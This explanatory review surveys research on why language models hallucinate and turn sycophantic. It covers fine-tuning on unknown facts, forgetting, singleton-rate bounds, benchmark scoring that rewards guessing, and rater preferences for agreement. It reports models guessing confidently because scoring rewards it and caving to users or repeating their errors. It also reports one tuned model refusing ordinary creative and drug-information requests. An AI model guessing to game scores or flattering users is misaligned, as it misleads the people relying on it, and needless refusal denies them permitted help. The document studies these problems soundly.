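According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Schulman pictured a model as holding a graph of facts from its training text, and fine-tuning as teaching it a function that turns those facts into answers. An example that gives "Sci-Fi" as the genre of *Star Wars* teaches the model to report a fact it already has. But if the model doesn't have the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, an example that gives the title teaches it to produce a film title even when it doesn't know the right one.

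The loss formula shows how this lesson can spread. Suppose the question is when Australia's parliament moved to Canberra, and the model either names a year or replies "I don't know". Let $a$ be the probability that it names a year, and $c$ the probability that the year is 1927 if it names one. If the example answer is "1927", the loss is

$$-\log(a\,c) = -\log a - \log c$$

Suppose two models both start at $a = 0.5$. The first recalls the date, with $c = 0.95$, so its loss is 0.69 + 0.05. The second mostly does not, with $c = 0.05$, so its loss is 0.69 + 3.00. The second model can reduce the 3.00 only by learning this date, which helps with no other question. It can eliminate the 0.69 by always naming a year, and that habit may carry over to every question about a date.

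Now suppose the writer didn't know the date and wrote "I don't know" as the example answer. The loss becomes $-\log(1-a)$, which doesn't depend on $c$, so training makes both models less likely to name a year. That is appropriate for the second model, but it teaches the first to withhold a date it would have got right 95% of the time.

The two errors accumulate over a whole dataset. Suppose the writers can answer 90% of the questions, the model can answer 60%, and whether the writers know an answer is unrelated to whether the model does. The loss is then lowest if the model answers 90% of the time whether or not it knows. On 100 questions, it gives 54 answers it knows, guesses 36 times, withholds 6 answers it knows, and admits ignorance only 4 times. Even a model that could tell perfectly what it knows would do best on this data by ignoring that information. Real datasets are probably less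 extreme, because writers and models both tend to lack obscure facts.

Goldberg concluded that developers must use reinforcement learning for questions that a model answers from memory. A model that makes up answers will usually be wrong, so reinforcement learning will give it a low score in the long run. Schulman proposed using example answers to teach the model how to express doubt and reinforcement learning to teach it when. That works only if the reward doesn't favor guessing. Schulman also saw a weakness in reward models, which give little indication of how much more accurate one answer is than another.

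Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections. The first was that in the InstructGPT results, instruction tuning reduced hallucinations and RLHF then increased them. But those figures measure details that are absent from a source text, and Goldberg's argument concerns only answers from memory. The second was that fine-tuning all of a model's weights might add the missing fact to its knowledge, so stating it would no longer be a guess.

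### What happens when a model learns new facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how learning new facts affects a model. To find out which questions the base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, could already answer, they put each one to it with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was right. About 36% of the facts, which came from the database Wikidata, were unknown. One was the location of a place called Benedict, for which the model gave Louisiana and New Mexico instead of the correct answer, Hubbard County.

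The team then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions not in the training data. The model gave a short answer to every question, so they used accuracy as a proxy for hallucination.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, the unknown examples had done almost no harm: removing them from the dataset made little difference. The damage came with longer training, up to 50 passes, as the model learned the rest. A simple regression fits the results well:

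$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

$K$ and $U$ are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole dataset. If half the dataset is unknown, the formula gives 40.6% when the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% once it has learned everything. So the second objection was right that fine-tuning can add missing facts, but the model then gets other questions wrong. It also got worse at kinds of question that were not in the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make it worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers that were not based on what it knew.

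They also took a dataset in which the model did not know half the answers and replaced those answers with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right, whereas the ordinary model answered everything and got 43% right. Out of 100 questions, the new model gave about 22 wrong answers instead of 57, but also about 36 correct answers instead of 43. Its accuracy on the questions it answered no longer fell with longer training.

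Another experiment, by Kang and colleagues (2024), suggests why relabeling works. As Gekhman and colleagues summarize the result, when a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, its response resembles the training answers to questions it didn't know. If those answers contained confident dates, the model defaults to giving a confident date, and if they were "I don't know", it defaults to abstaining. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports the related finding that the answers to newly learned facts become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

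These experiments used short factual questions, and Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm in their experiment, but a developer who tunes a model on many tasks at once may not find one stopping point that works for all of them.

### Removing claims the model cannot recall

If unknown facts are the problem, developers can take them out of the example answers. Becker and colleagues call this knowledge-aligned fine-tuning, and tested several versions on ordinary instruction data: 3,468 English prompts with answers from volunteers. Their own main method, Recall Rewrite, works claim by claim:

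1. An assistant model, GPT-5 mini, splits each example answer into single claims and picks out those that depend on knowledge.
2. It writes five differently worded questions about each of these claims, and the base model answers each question twice.
3. GPT-5 mini judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions draw a supporting answer and no more than two draw a contradicting one.
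4. GPT-5 mini rewrites the example answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

For the base model Qwen3-4B, this removed 8,199 of 39,853 knowledge-dependent claims and turned 302 answers into refusals. Many of the removed claims were true. For example, one answer correctly said that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model answered 27%, dark matter's share of all mass and energy, all ten times, so the rewritten answer left the figure out.

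Becker and colleagues then asked the tuned models for biographies of 500 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia:

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Base model's own answers | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Base model's own answers, fact-checked | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| Original answers without low-confidence claims | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
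| Original answers without unrecalled claims (Recall Rewrite) | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite made the biographies much more accurate but halved the number of true claims. The percentages imply that false claims fell by about 7,000, from roughly 9,000 to 2,000, while true claims fell by roughly 2,500.

About 1,400 of the lost true claims were about people the new model refused to describe. Readers lose little from these refusals. For 224 of the 252, fewer than 40% of the ordinary model's claims about the same person were true, and only one of its biographies was mostly right. The ordinary model described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had won a television talent show. The other 1,100 or so were lost from biographies that both models wrote, where the average number of true claims fell from 14.7 to 10.3. This loss is more serious, because the new model still wrote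 about these people but gave readers less correct information.

The new model also refused some requests it could have handled. In a second test on 500 varied topics, it refused to describe the blood thinner Lovenox, even though the ordinary model made 21 claims about the drug and all were correct. On a test of instruction following, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. The rewriting step had wrongly put refusals to such requests into the training data, so better rewriting might avoid this. Removing low-confidence claims looks like the better choice for a developer who wants fewer errors without losing coverage, because it raised accuracy by nine points and kept almost all the true claims.

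Because Recall Rewrite also adds refusals and shortens answers, the table alone doesn't show that unknown claims cause hallucinations. Becker and colleagues therefore trained three more models on the same prompts, each with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals, and varied only which knowledge-dependent claims the ordinary answers kept. When the answers kept only known claims, 51.8% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported. The figure was 39.5% when they kept equal numbers of known and unknown claims, and 39.1% when they kept only unknown claims.

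The refusals differed even more. All three models had trained on the same number of refusals, yet the first refused to write 214 biographies, the second 13 and the third 4. This fits Schulman's argument that a model can learn to refuse when it lacks the facts only if its other examples don't show it answering without them. The near-identical results at 50% and 0% suggest that a moderate share of unknown claims is enough to undo the benefit. The experiment used one base model and one dataset, and the answers with only known claims were somewhat longer, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

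The study also bears on Goldberg's claim that reinforcement learning is necessary. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the share of supported claims in biographies was 30.7% after the official instruction tuning, 45.7% after preference training and 51.8% after verifiable-reward training, with no loss of true claims. Recall Rewrite reached 47.3% from the same base model with instruction tuning alone, though with fewer true claims. Goldberg was right that later training can help but wrong to rule out supervised methods, because a developer can find out much of what a model knows by asking it repeatedly.

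*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) leaves doubtful claims in the example answers but discourages the model from learning them with confidence. On tokens that state a doubtful fact, it adds a penalty proportional to $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the example's token. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.69 at $p = 0.5$ and 2.3 at $p = 0.9$. For three base models, the average score on three factual tests was 0.5, 2.8 and 1.4 points higher than with ordinary instruction tuning.

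These results only weakly support Schulman's explanation. The models had reference texts to work from in the tests, and the risk ratings measured how well supported a claim was, not whether the model knew it. The smallest gain may also be noise, because at three other penalty strengths the same model scored between 0.4 points below ordinary tuning and 0.1 points above it.

### Forgetting as a rival explanation

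A model may also give wrong answers after fine-tuning because learning new facts has damaged its memory of old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue for this explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They rebuilt the setup of the 2024 study, which Gekhman also led, with smaller open models. They trained a model on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it didn't know, then tested the model on other facts it had known well. In the main experiments, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on these test facts peaked at 93% and fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. When the team trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

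To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After training on a million new facts, accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 percentage points with the name-like places and by at most 4 with the identifiers. The team had reasoned that both kinds should do similar harm if the model were merely learning to answer without knowledge, so the difference counts against that explanation. It also counts against the idea that the model was running out of room, since it had learned equally many facts in both cases.

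In between, the team tried names with one or two parts replaced by random characters. With 10,000 new facts, the more closely a set of names resembled real cities in the base model's internal representations, the more the model forgot:

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
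| Names with one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. Each subject $x$ has an internal vector $k_x$, and each answer $y$ has an output vector $u_y$. The network gives every possible answer a score and returns the highest. One training step on a new fact, with subject $j$ and answer $b$, changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by approximately

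$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_b - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the training step, $\bar{u}$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The last factor measures how much the two subjects overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan. If enough of these increases add up, the model answers "Greece" for Milan instead of "Italy". A random identifier overlaps little with Milan, so training on one hardly affects the answer for Milan.

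Their proposed remedy resembles the KL penalty in RLHF. They train the model on known facts for one pass, save a copy, and then penalize the model for moving away from the copy's output probabilities while it learns the new facts. This cut the loss of old knowledge from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. In ordinary instruction tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, accuracy on held-out facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard training and 1.7 with the penalty.

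### Telling forgetting from guessing

Forgetting produces errors on questions the base model could answer, whereas a habit of guessing does most of its harm on questions it never could. Kaplan and colleagues define hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model previously got right, and they tested only facts it had known well. A habit of always answering would do little damage there, because the model's best guess is usually correct. Their experiments are therefore good evidence of forgetting, but they can't rule out that models also learn to guess. A model might also treat random identifiers as a special kind of question, so a habit learned from them would not carry over to real cities.

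Forgetting doesn't explain the refusals that Becker and colleagues observed. A model that has forgotten more should refuse more, yet the models trained on unknown claims refused far less. The invented singer is also hard to explain as forgetting unless the base model had learned who Maja Jager was.

The 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues contains signs of both forgetting and a general habit of guessing. When they trained a model only on unknown facts for 50 passes, its accuracy on facts the base model had always got right fell from 96% at the best stopping point to 56%, which looks like forgetting. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question unrelated to the training data, which fits a general habit of guessing. That drop was smaller than the drop on the kinds in the training data, as we would expect if overlap with the training data also matters.

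Both explanations can therefore hold, and Kaplan and colleagues say that they are not mutually exclusive. For a particular error, a developer can ask the base model the same question several times. If the base model usually answers correctly, fine-tuning has damaged the model's knowledge of the fact or its ability to recall it. If the base model never does, the tuned model is guessing. In a cleaner experiment, researchers would teach a model facts about random identifiers, include some refusals in the training data, and then ask it about real people it has never known. If the model stopped refusing but still remembered its old facts, it would have learned to guess without forgetting.

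The choice of remedy depends on which of the two mechanisms is responsible. Penalizing drift protects what the model already knew, but doesn't train it to admit ignorance about an obscure archer. Removing unknown claims from the examples should help with both, because it leaves few new facts to interfere with old ones and few examples of answering without knowledge. But it can't help a developer who is fine-tuning the model to teach it new facts.

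## The view that models make things up because guessing is rewarded

Schulman and Goldberg attributed hallucination to example answers that contain facts the model hasn't learned. Another explanation is that pretraining leads a model to make up facts even when its training text has no errors, and that most training and testing after instruction tuning gives a lucky guess more credit than "I don't know".

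Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala started this line of work with *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which proved a result about pretraining. They and two colleagues generalized the result and added an argument about testing in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

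### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying who ate a tuna sandwich, where, when and why. People post such sentences all the time, so a model that predicts text well must give them a fair amount of probability. But when a model writes one, it is almost certainly false, because countless such sentences are plausible and few are true.

To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with the task of judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text, which is free of errors, and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It computes the probability it would give each statement and judges the statement valid if that probability is above a threshold. The theorem states that a model that judges badly must also write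 errors:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The left side is the probability that the model writes an error. $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its failure rate on the test, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements. Their ratio is small for many kinds of fact. For example, a person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. The last term, $\delta$, covers statements to which the model gives a probability above the threshold, $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. It is the difference between how often the model writes these statements and how often they occur in the training text.

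The proof treats the model's two kinds of misclassification separately. If the model classifies a falsehood as valid, it gives that falsehood a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The falsehood's probability in the test is only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

Suppose the model classifies some valid statements as false, and that these make up a share $q$ of the training text and hence $q/2$ of the test. Statements below the threshold must then also make up a share $q$ of the model's own output, to within $\delta$. There are only $|\mathcal{V}|$ valid statements, and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so they can fill very little of that share and the rest must be errors.

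Suppose the training text never gives a person's birthday, and a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as false. This is correct for all the false dates but wrong for the true one, which makes up half the test. The misclassification rate is therefore 50%, $\delta$ is zero, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model actually writes a false date 364 times out of 365, which is also about 99.7%.

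A model can also make errors because it is the wrong kind of model for the task. Trigram models, common in the 1980s, predict each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it can't choose between "her mind" and "his mind". Averaged over this sentence and the same one about a man, it must be wrong at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues give a modern example in which DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials. It reads text in chunks such as "EEP" rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counted correctly.

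### Facts that appear only once

How often a model has to guess depends on how many facts its training text leaves out. Nobody can list the missing facts, but a method devised by Alan Turing estimates their share. Suppose the training text mentions Einstein's birthday 80 times and the birthdays of 20 other people once each. If we remove one of these 100 mentions at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 99 don't include that birthday. By the same reasoning, the next mention added should be of a new person's birthday about 20% of the time.

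This 20% is the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the total number of mentions (not the number of people, which would give 20 out of 21). If questions come in the same proportions as the mentions, about 20% will be about people the model has never encountered. A model that always names a date will get nearly all of those wrong, so it will hallucinate on about 20% of questions.

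The number of people with one mention each, 20 in this case, only indicates how many more people are missing from the training text. Those 20 are not the source of these errors, because a model can memorize a date it has seen once, and the best model in the proof does so.

For $N$ training examples, the exact result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} + \delta \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - \varepsilon_N, \qquad \varepsilon_N = \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

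Here $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate and $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term $\varepsilon_N$ allows for chance in the sample. With 100 million mentions of birthdays, 20 million of them singletons, the error rate is at least 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18%, minus $\delta$. Kalai and colleagues show that a model with $\delta = 0$ can keep its error rate to about 20.1% in this case, so the bound is close to the best possible. With a million mentions, the allowance for chance grows to 12 points and the bound falls to 8%.

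The theory fits the fact that models rarely get country capitals wrong, because capitals appear many times in any large collection of text and so have a singleton rate near zero. Kalai and colleagues also cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

The singleton bound doesn't explain why models invent references to books and articles, which is one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Most publications appear on several web pages, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for these errors and suggested that a network may be too small to store every title alongside everything else it must learn.

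### Calibration and abstention

For simplicity, the bound assumes that the training text contains no errors, and that each fact is random, unrelated to the others, and can be stated in only one way. It also assumes that questions arrive with the same frequencies as in training. Kalai and colleagues admit that this last assumption is unrealistic, and expect more errors when it fails. That seems right for people who ask about obscure subjects, but those who ask mostly about celebrities should see fewer errors.

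The most important assumption is calibration, meaning that $\delta$ is small. Calibration usually means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, but $\delta$ measures only whether the model writes high-probability statements as often as they appear in the training text. Pretraining should make $\delta$ small. If such statements made up 40% of the training text but only 30% of what the model writes, scaling up all their probabilities by the same factor and reducing the rest to compensate would lower the loss. A model near the end of training should have no such easy improvement left.

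OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 offer some support, since the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala point out that they study a different kind of calibration.

The bound allows a model to avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Suppose 90% of the questions about birthdays in the training text are followed by a date and the other 10% by "I don't know". A calibrated model that has learned none of the dates will copy these proportions, so it will guess 90% of the time, and nearly all its guesses will be wrong. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but its abstention rate is 90 percentage points higher than the training text's, which gives it a $\delta$ of 0.9 and reduces the bound to zero. Adding abstentions to the training text therefore doesn't solve the problem, because a model can match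 their frequency without abstaining on the questions it can't answer.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, although other researchers have argued that it is unavoidable in general. Later training can remove the errors, but only by making the model's outputs match the frequencies in its training text less closely.

Later training can make a model less calibrated by making it abstain more or guess more confidently. Kalai and Vempala interpreted GPT-4's loss of calibration as a tradeoff for fewer hallucinations. But according to a summary of Vempala's talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, later training encourages confident guessing because it penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as an error. The GPT-4 measurements can't show which happened, because the multiple-choice test had no option to abstain.

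### Right-or-wrong scoring

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Let $a$ again be the probability that the model gives an answer and $c$ the probability that this answer is right. The expected score is $a \times c$, so answering more often can never lower it. At $c = 0.05$, a model that answers all of 100 questions scores about 5 points and makes about 95 false statements, while a model that always abstains scores 0. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that, under this kind of scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

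"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also reviews ten influential benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine use right-or-wrong scoring. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 5 or 6 points for a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 for one that doesn't meaningfully help, so an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a response with hallucinations.

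On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. Ranking the two models by accuracy therefore puts o4-mini first, even though it made almost four times as many errors.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the preprint, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The argument is that the effect is indirect, because developers use the scores to choose their data, methods and final models. This is plausible, since OpenAI and Google publish results on many of the same benchmarks when they release a model. But a list of popular benchmarks doesn't show how much they influenced any particular model, and Kalai and colleagues ran no experiment to measure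 this.

### Scoring with a penalty for errors

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target $t$, and scoring it accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is then

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $c$ is greater than $t$. At a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The preprint says 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the version in *Nature*.) A model with a 60% chance of being right can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 75% it breaks even, and at 90% it can expect 0.6 points. Giving 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for an error creates the same incentive.

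Deducting marks for wrong answers is an old idea that the American SAT and several Indian entrance exams have used. Kalai and colleagues add that the penalty should be stated in the question, so that a model can adjust its caution to it and developers needn't agree on one correct penalty. They also want penalties built into established benchmarks, because they doubt that a few extra hallucination tests can outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

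GPT-5-mini's accuracy on SimpleQA depended on the stated scoring rule. When the question included the rule that only correct answers counted, the model abstained on only 1.5% of questions and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its score on the ordinary test had been lower because it abstained, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly.

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether scoring affects which methods look worth adopting. They had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The table gives the average score per question without this check and then with it:

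| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced errors in all four models, but a developer judging only by accuracy would have rejected it every time. With a penalty for errors, the check scored better every time, even when the question didn't mention the penalty, so the penalty itself reversed the preference. Stating the penalty mostly helped the unchecked models. With stated penalties of 3 or 9, all four unchecked models scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered. The experiment involved no training, so it shows that scoring can change which method a developer prefers, but not that new scoring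 would lead to models that hallucinate less.

### Training on right-or-wrong rewards

In verifiable-reward training, the score is itself the training signal. If the accuracy $c$ of a model's answers to some kind of question can't improve, the model can earn more reward only by answering a larger share $a$ of those questions. With a penalty of $L$ points for each error, the expected reward becomes $a\,(c - L(1-c))$, so answering more often increases the reward only when $c$ is above $L/(1+L)$.

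Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) looked for this effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else. They then gave the models unanswerable questions, such as word problems missing a key number, and prompted them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

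All four models abstained less after training. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct abstained on 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Across the four models and three sets of questions, only one of the twelve abstention rates was above 10% after training.

The team repeated the training after replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The Qwen model now abstained on 85% of the same word problems, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 90% to 85%. The smallest model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training set.

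Shi and colleagues tested the same models before and after training, so they can attribute the drop in abstention to the training, but they can't tell how much of the drop came from the scoring rule. Every problem in the standard training set was meant to have an answer, so "I don't know" never earned a reward. Their remedy changed the problems but kept right-or-wrong scoring, which suggests that such scoring does less harm when "I don't know" is sometimes the right answer. They also counted a response as abstaining only if the answer box contained the exact phrase "I don't know", so a model that explained that a number was missing but boxed something else counted as having answered.

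The remedy also worked on factual questions without an answer, such as where all aliens live. The Qwen model abstained on 99% of these, compared with 9% after standard training. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. But all their tests with answerable questions were in mathematics, so the model might have learned to reply "I don't know" to anything that isn't a mathematics problem. Testing it on ordinary factual questions would have shown whether it had.

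Right-or-wrong rewards don't always make a model less accurate. Becker and colleagues found that Olmo 3's biographies became more accurate after verifiable-reward training. Their test measured the accuracy of what the model wrote, not its tendency to abstain, so both results can hold.

A well-known case from 2025 involves three of OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. When it released o3 and o4-mini in April of that year, OpenAI (2025) published their results next to those of the older o1. PersonQA is the company's own set of questions about people:

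| Test | Result | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA | Hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |
| PersonQA | Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA | Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |

OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more true claims and more false ones. The figures fit this explanation. If both rates are shares of all questions, o1 gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to 37% of PersonQA questions, compared with 8% for o3. The 29-point increase in answers consisted of 12 points of right answers and 17 points of wrong ones. o3 therefore beats o1 by 12 points on accuracy, but if one point were deducted for each error, o3 would score 26 and o1 would score 31. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's results partly to its size, since smaller models know less.

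This is only weak evidence that training rewarded guessing, although it is what we would expect if it had. OpenAI trained all three models with large-scale reinforcement learning, and they differ in other ways that the company hasn't described. OpenAI wrote that it needed more research to understand the cause. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) doubted that the PersonQA result deserved the dozens of headlines it got, and noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of the test.

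### Objections and the response from benchmarks

Making models more accurate or teaching them to search the web would reduce the number of guesses, but models would still guess when they didn't know the answer. OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. Kalai and colleagues add that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing.

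A more serious difficulty is that users rarely say how confident they want an assistant to be. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, but a wrong guess about how many people an elevator can carry may be dangerous. A model could follow every stated confidence target and still misjudge the risk when nobody states one. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated penalty are closer to real use, but they defend stated penalties as a practical compromise because testers would struggle to agree on the harm of each possible error.

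Sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" is also crude. It has no category for hedged answers such as "I'd guess 1927, but check", and it treats a biography with one false date like one that is false throughout. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge both problems but argue that the three categories are better than just right and wrong.

Some newer tests do penalize errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a 6,000-question test with an index that deducts points for wrong answers but not for abstentions. Only three leading models scored above zero at its launch. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but the index ranked them differently because Grok 4 gave wrong answers to 64% of the questions it didn't get right, and GPT-5 to 81%. The test's prompt, as quoted in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer but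 not how much better, so the model still can't calculate when a guess is worthwhile. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic has also begun to report a "net score" that deducts one point for each error, which makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. But a model that got every question wrong and reported 0% confidence each time would have a perfect calibration score, so calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. These additions also don't change the scoring of established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a programming test on which a patch that doesn't work still scores the same as an admission that the model couldn't find one.

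## The view that models flatter because people reward agreement

If raters tend to choose answers that agree with the user, preference training will teach a model to agree. Sharma and colleagues trace the general worry to the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who warned in 2021 that such training could produce answers that appeal to raters but are wrong. Their own study is still the main evidence that raters' preferences contribute to sycophancy.

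### Sycophancy in five assistants

The study tested Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Claude 2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's LLaMA 2 chat model on four tasks. Three tested for biased feedback, backing down when asked "Are you sure?" and agreement with a suggested answer. The fourth tested whether an assistant repeats a user's mistake. For the fourth, Sharma and colleagues took 15 famous poems that every assistant could attribute correctly, credited each to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis. The assistants frequently repeated the error. Claude 2 recognized a poem by John Donne when the user named no author, but analyzed it as Sylvia Plath's when the user said it was hers.

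GPT-4 changed 32% of its answers when challenged, and Claude 1.3 changed 86%. More answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The pattern was similar for answers with a stated confidence of at least 95%, so the changes were not limited to guesses.

Some of this behavior may be reasonable, since a user's doubt is weak evidence of a mistake. The tests also can't show that human feedback caused it, because all five assistants were trained with such feedback. Sharma and colleagues therefore looked at the feedback itself.

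### What raters' choices reward

They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness, in which people had marked the answer they preferred. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the human choice:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

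Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if answer $B$ does, and 0 if they are about equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much raters favor the feature. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the difference in reward written as a weighted sum. It predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

In Sharma and colleagues' main analysis, matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was the strongest predictor of which answer raters preferred. But the effects were small. With everything else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Raters also favored truthful answers. When the researchers varied the data and the set of features, agreement was always among the strongest predictors but sometimes ranked below an authoritative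 tone.

The agreement feature also covers more than sycophancy. GPT-4 had to pick the answer that agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", so a recipe that respects a user's dislike of mushrooms would count as agreement. Part of the effect may therefore reflect ordinary helpfulness.

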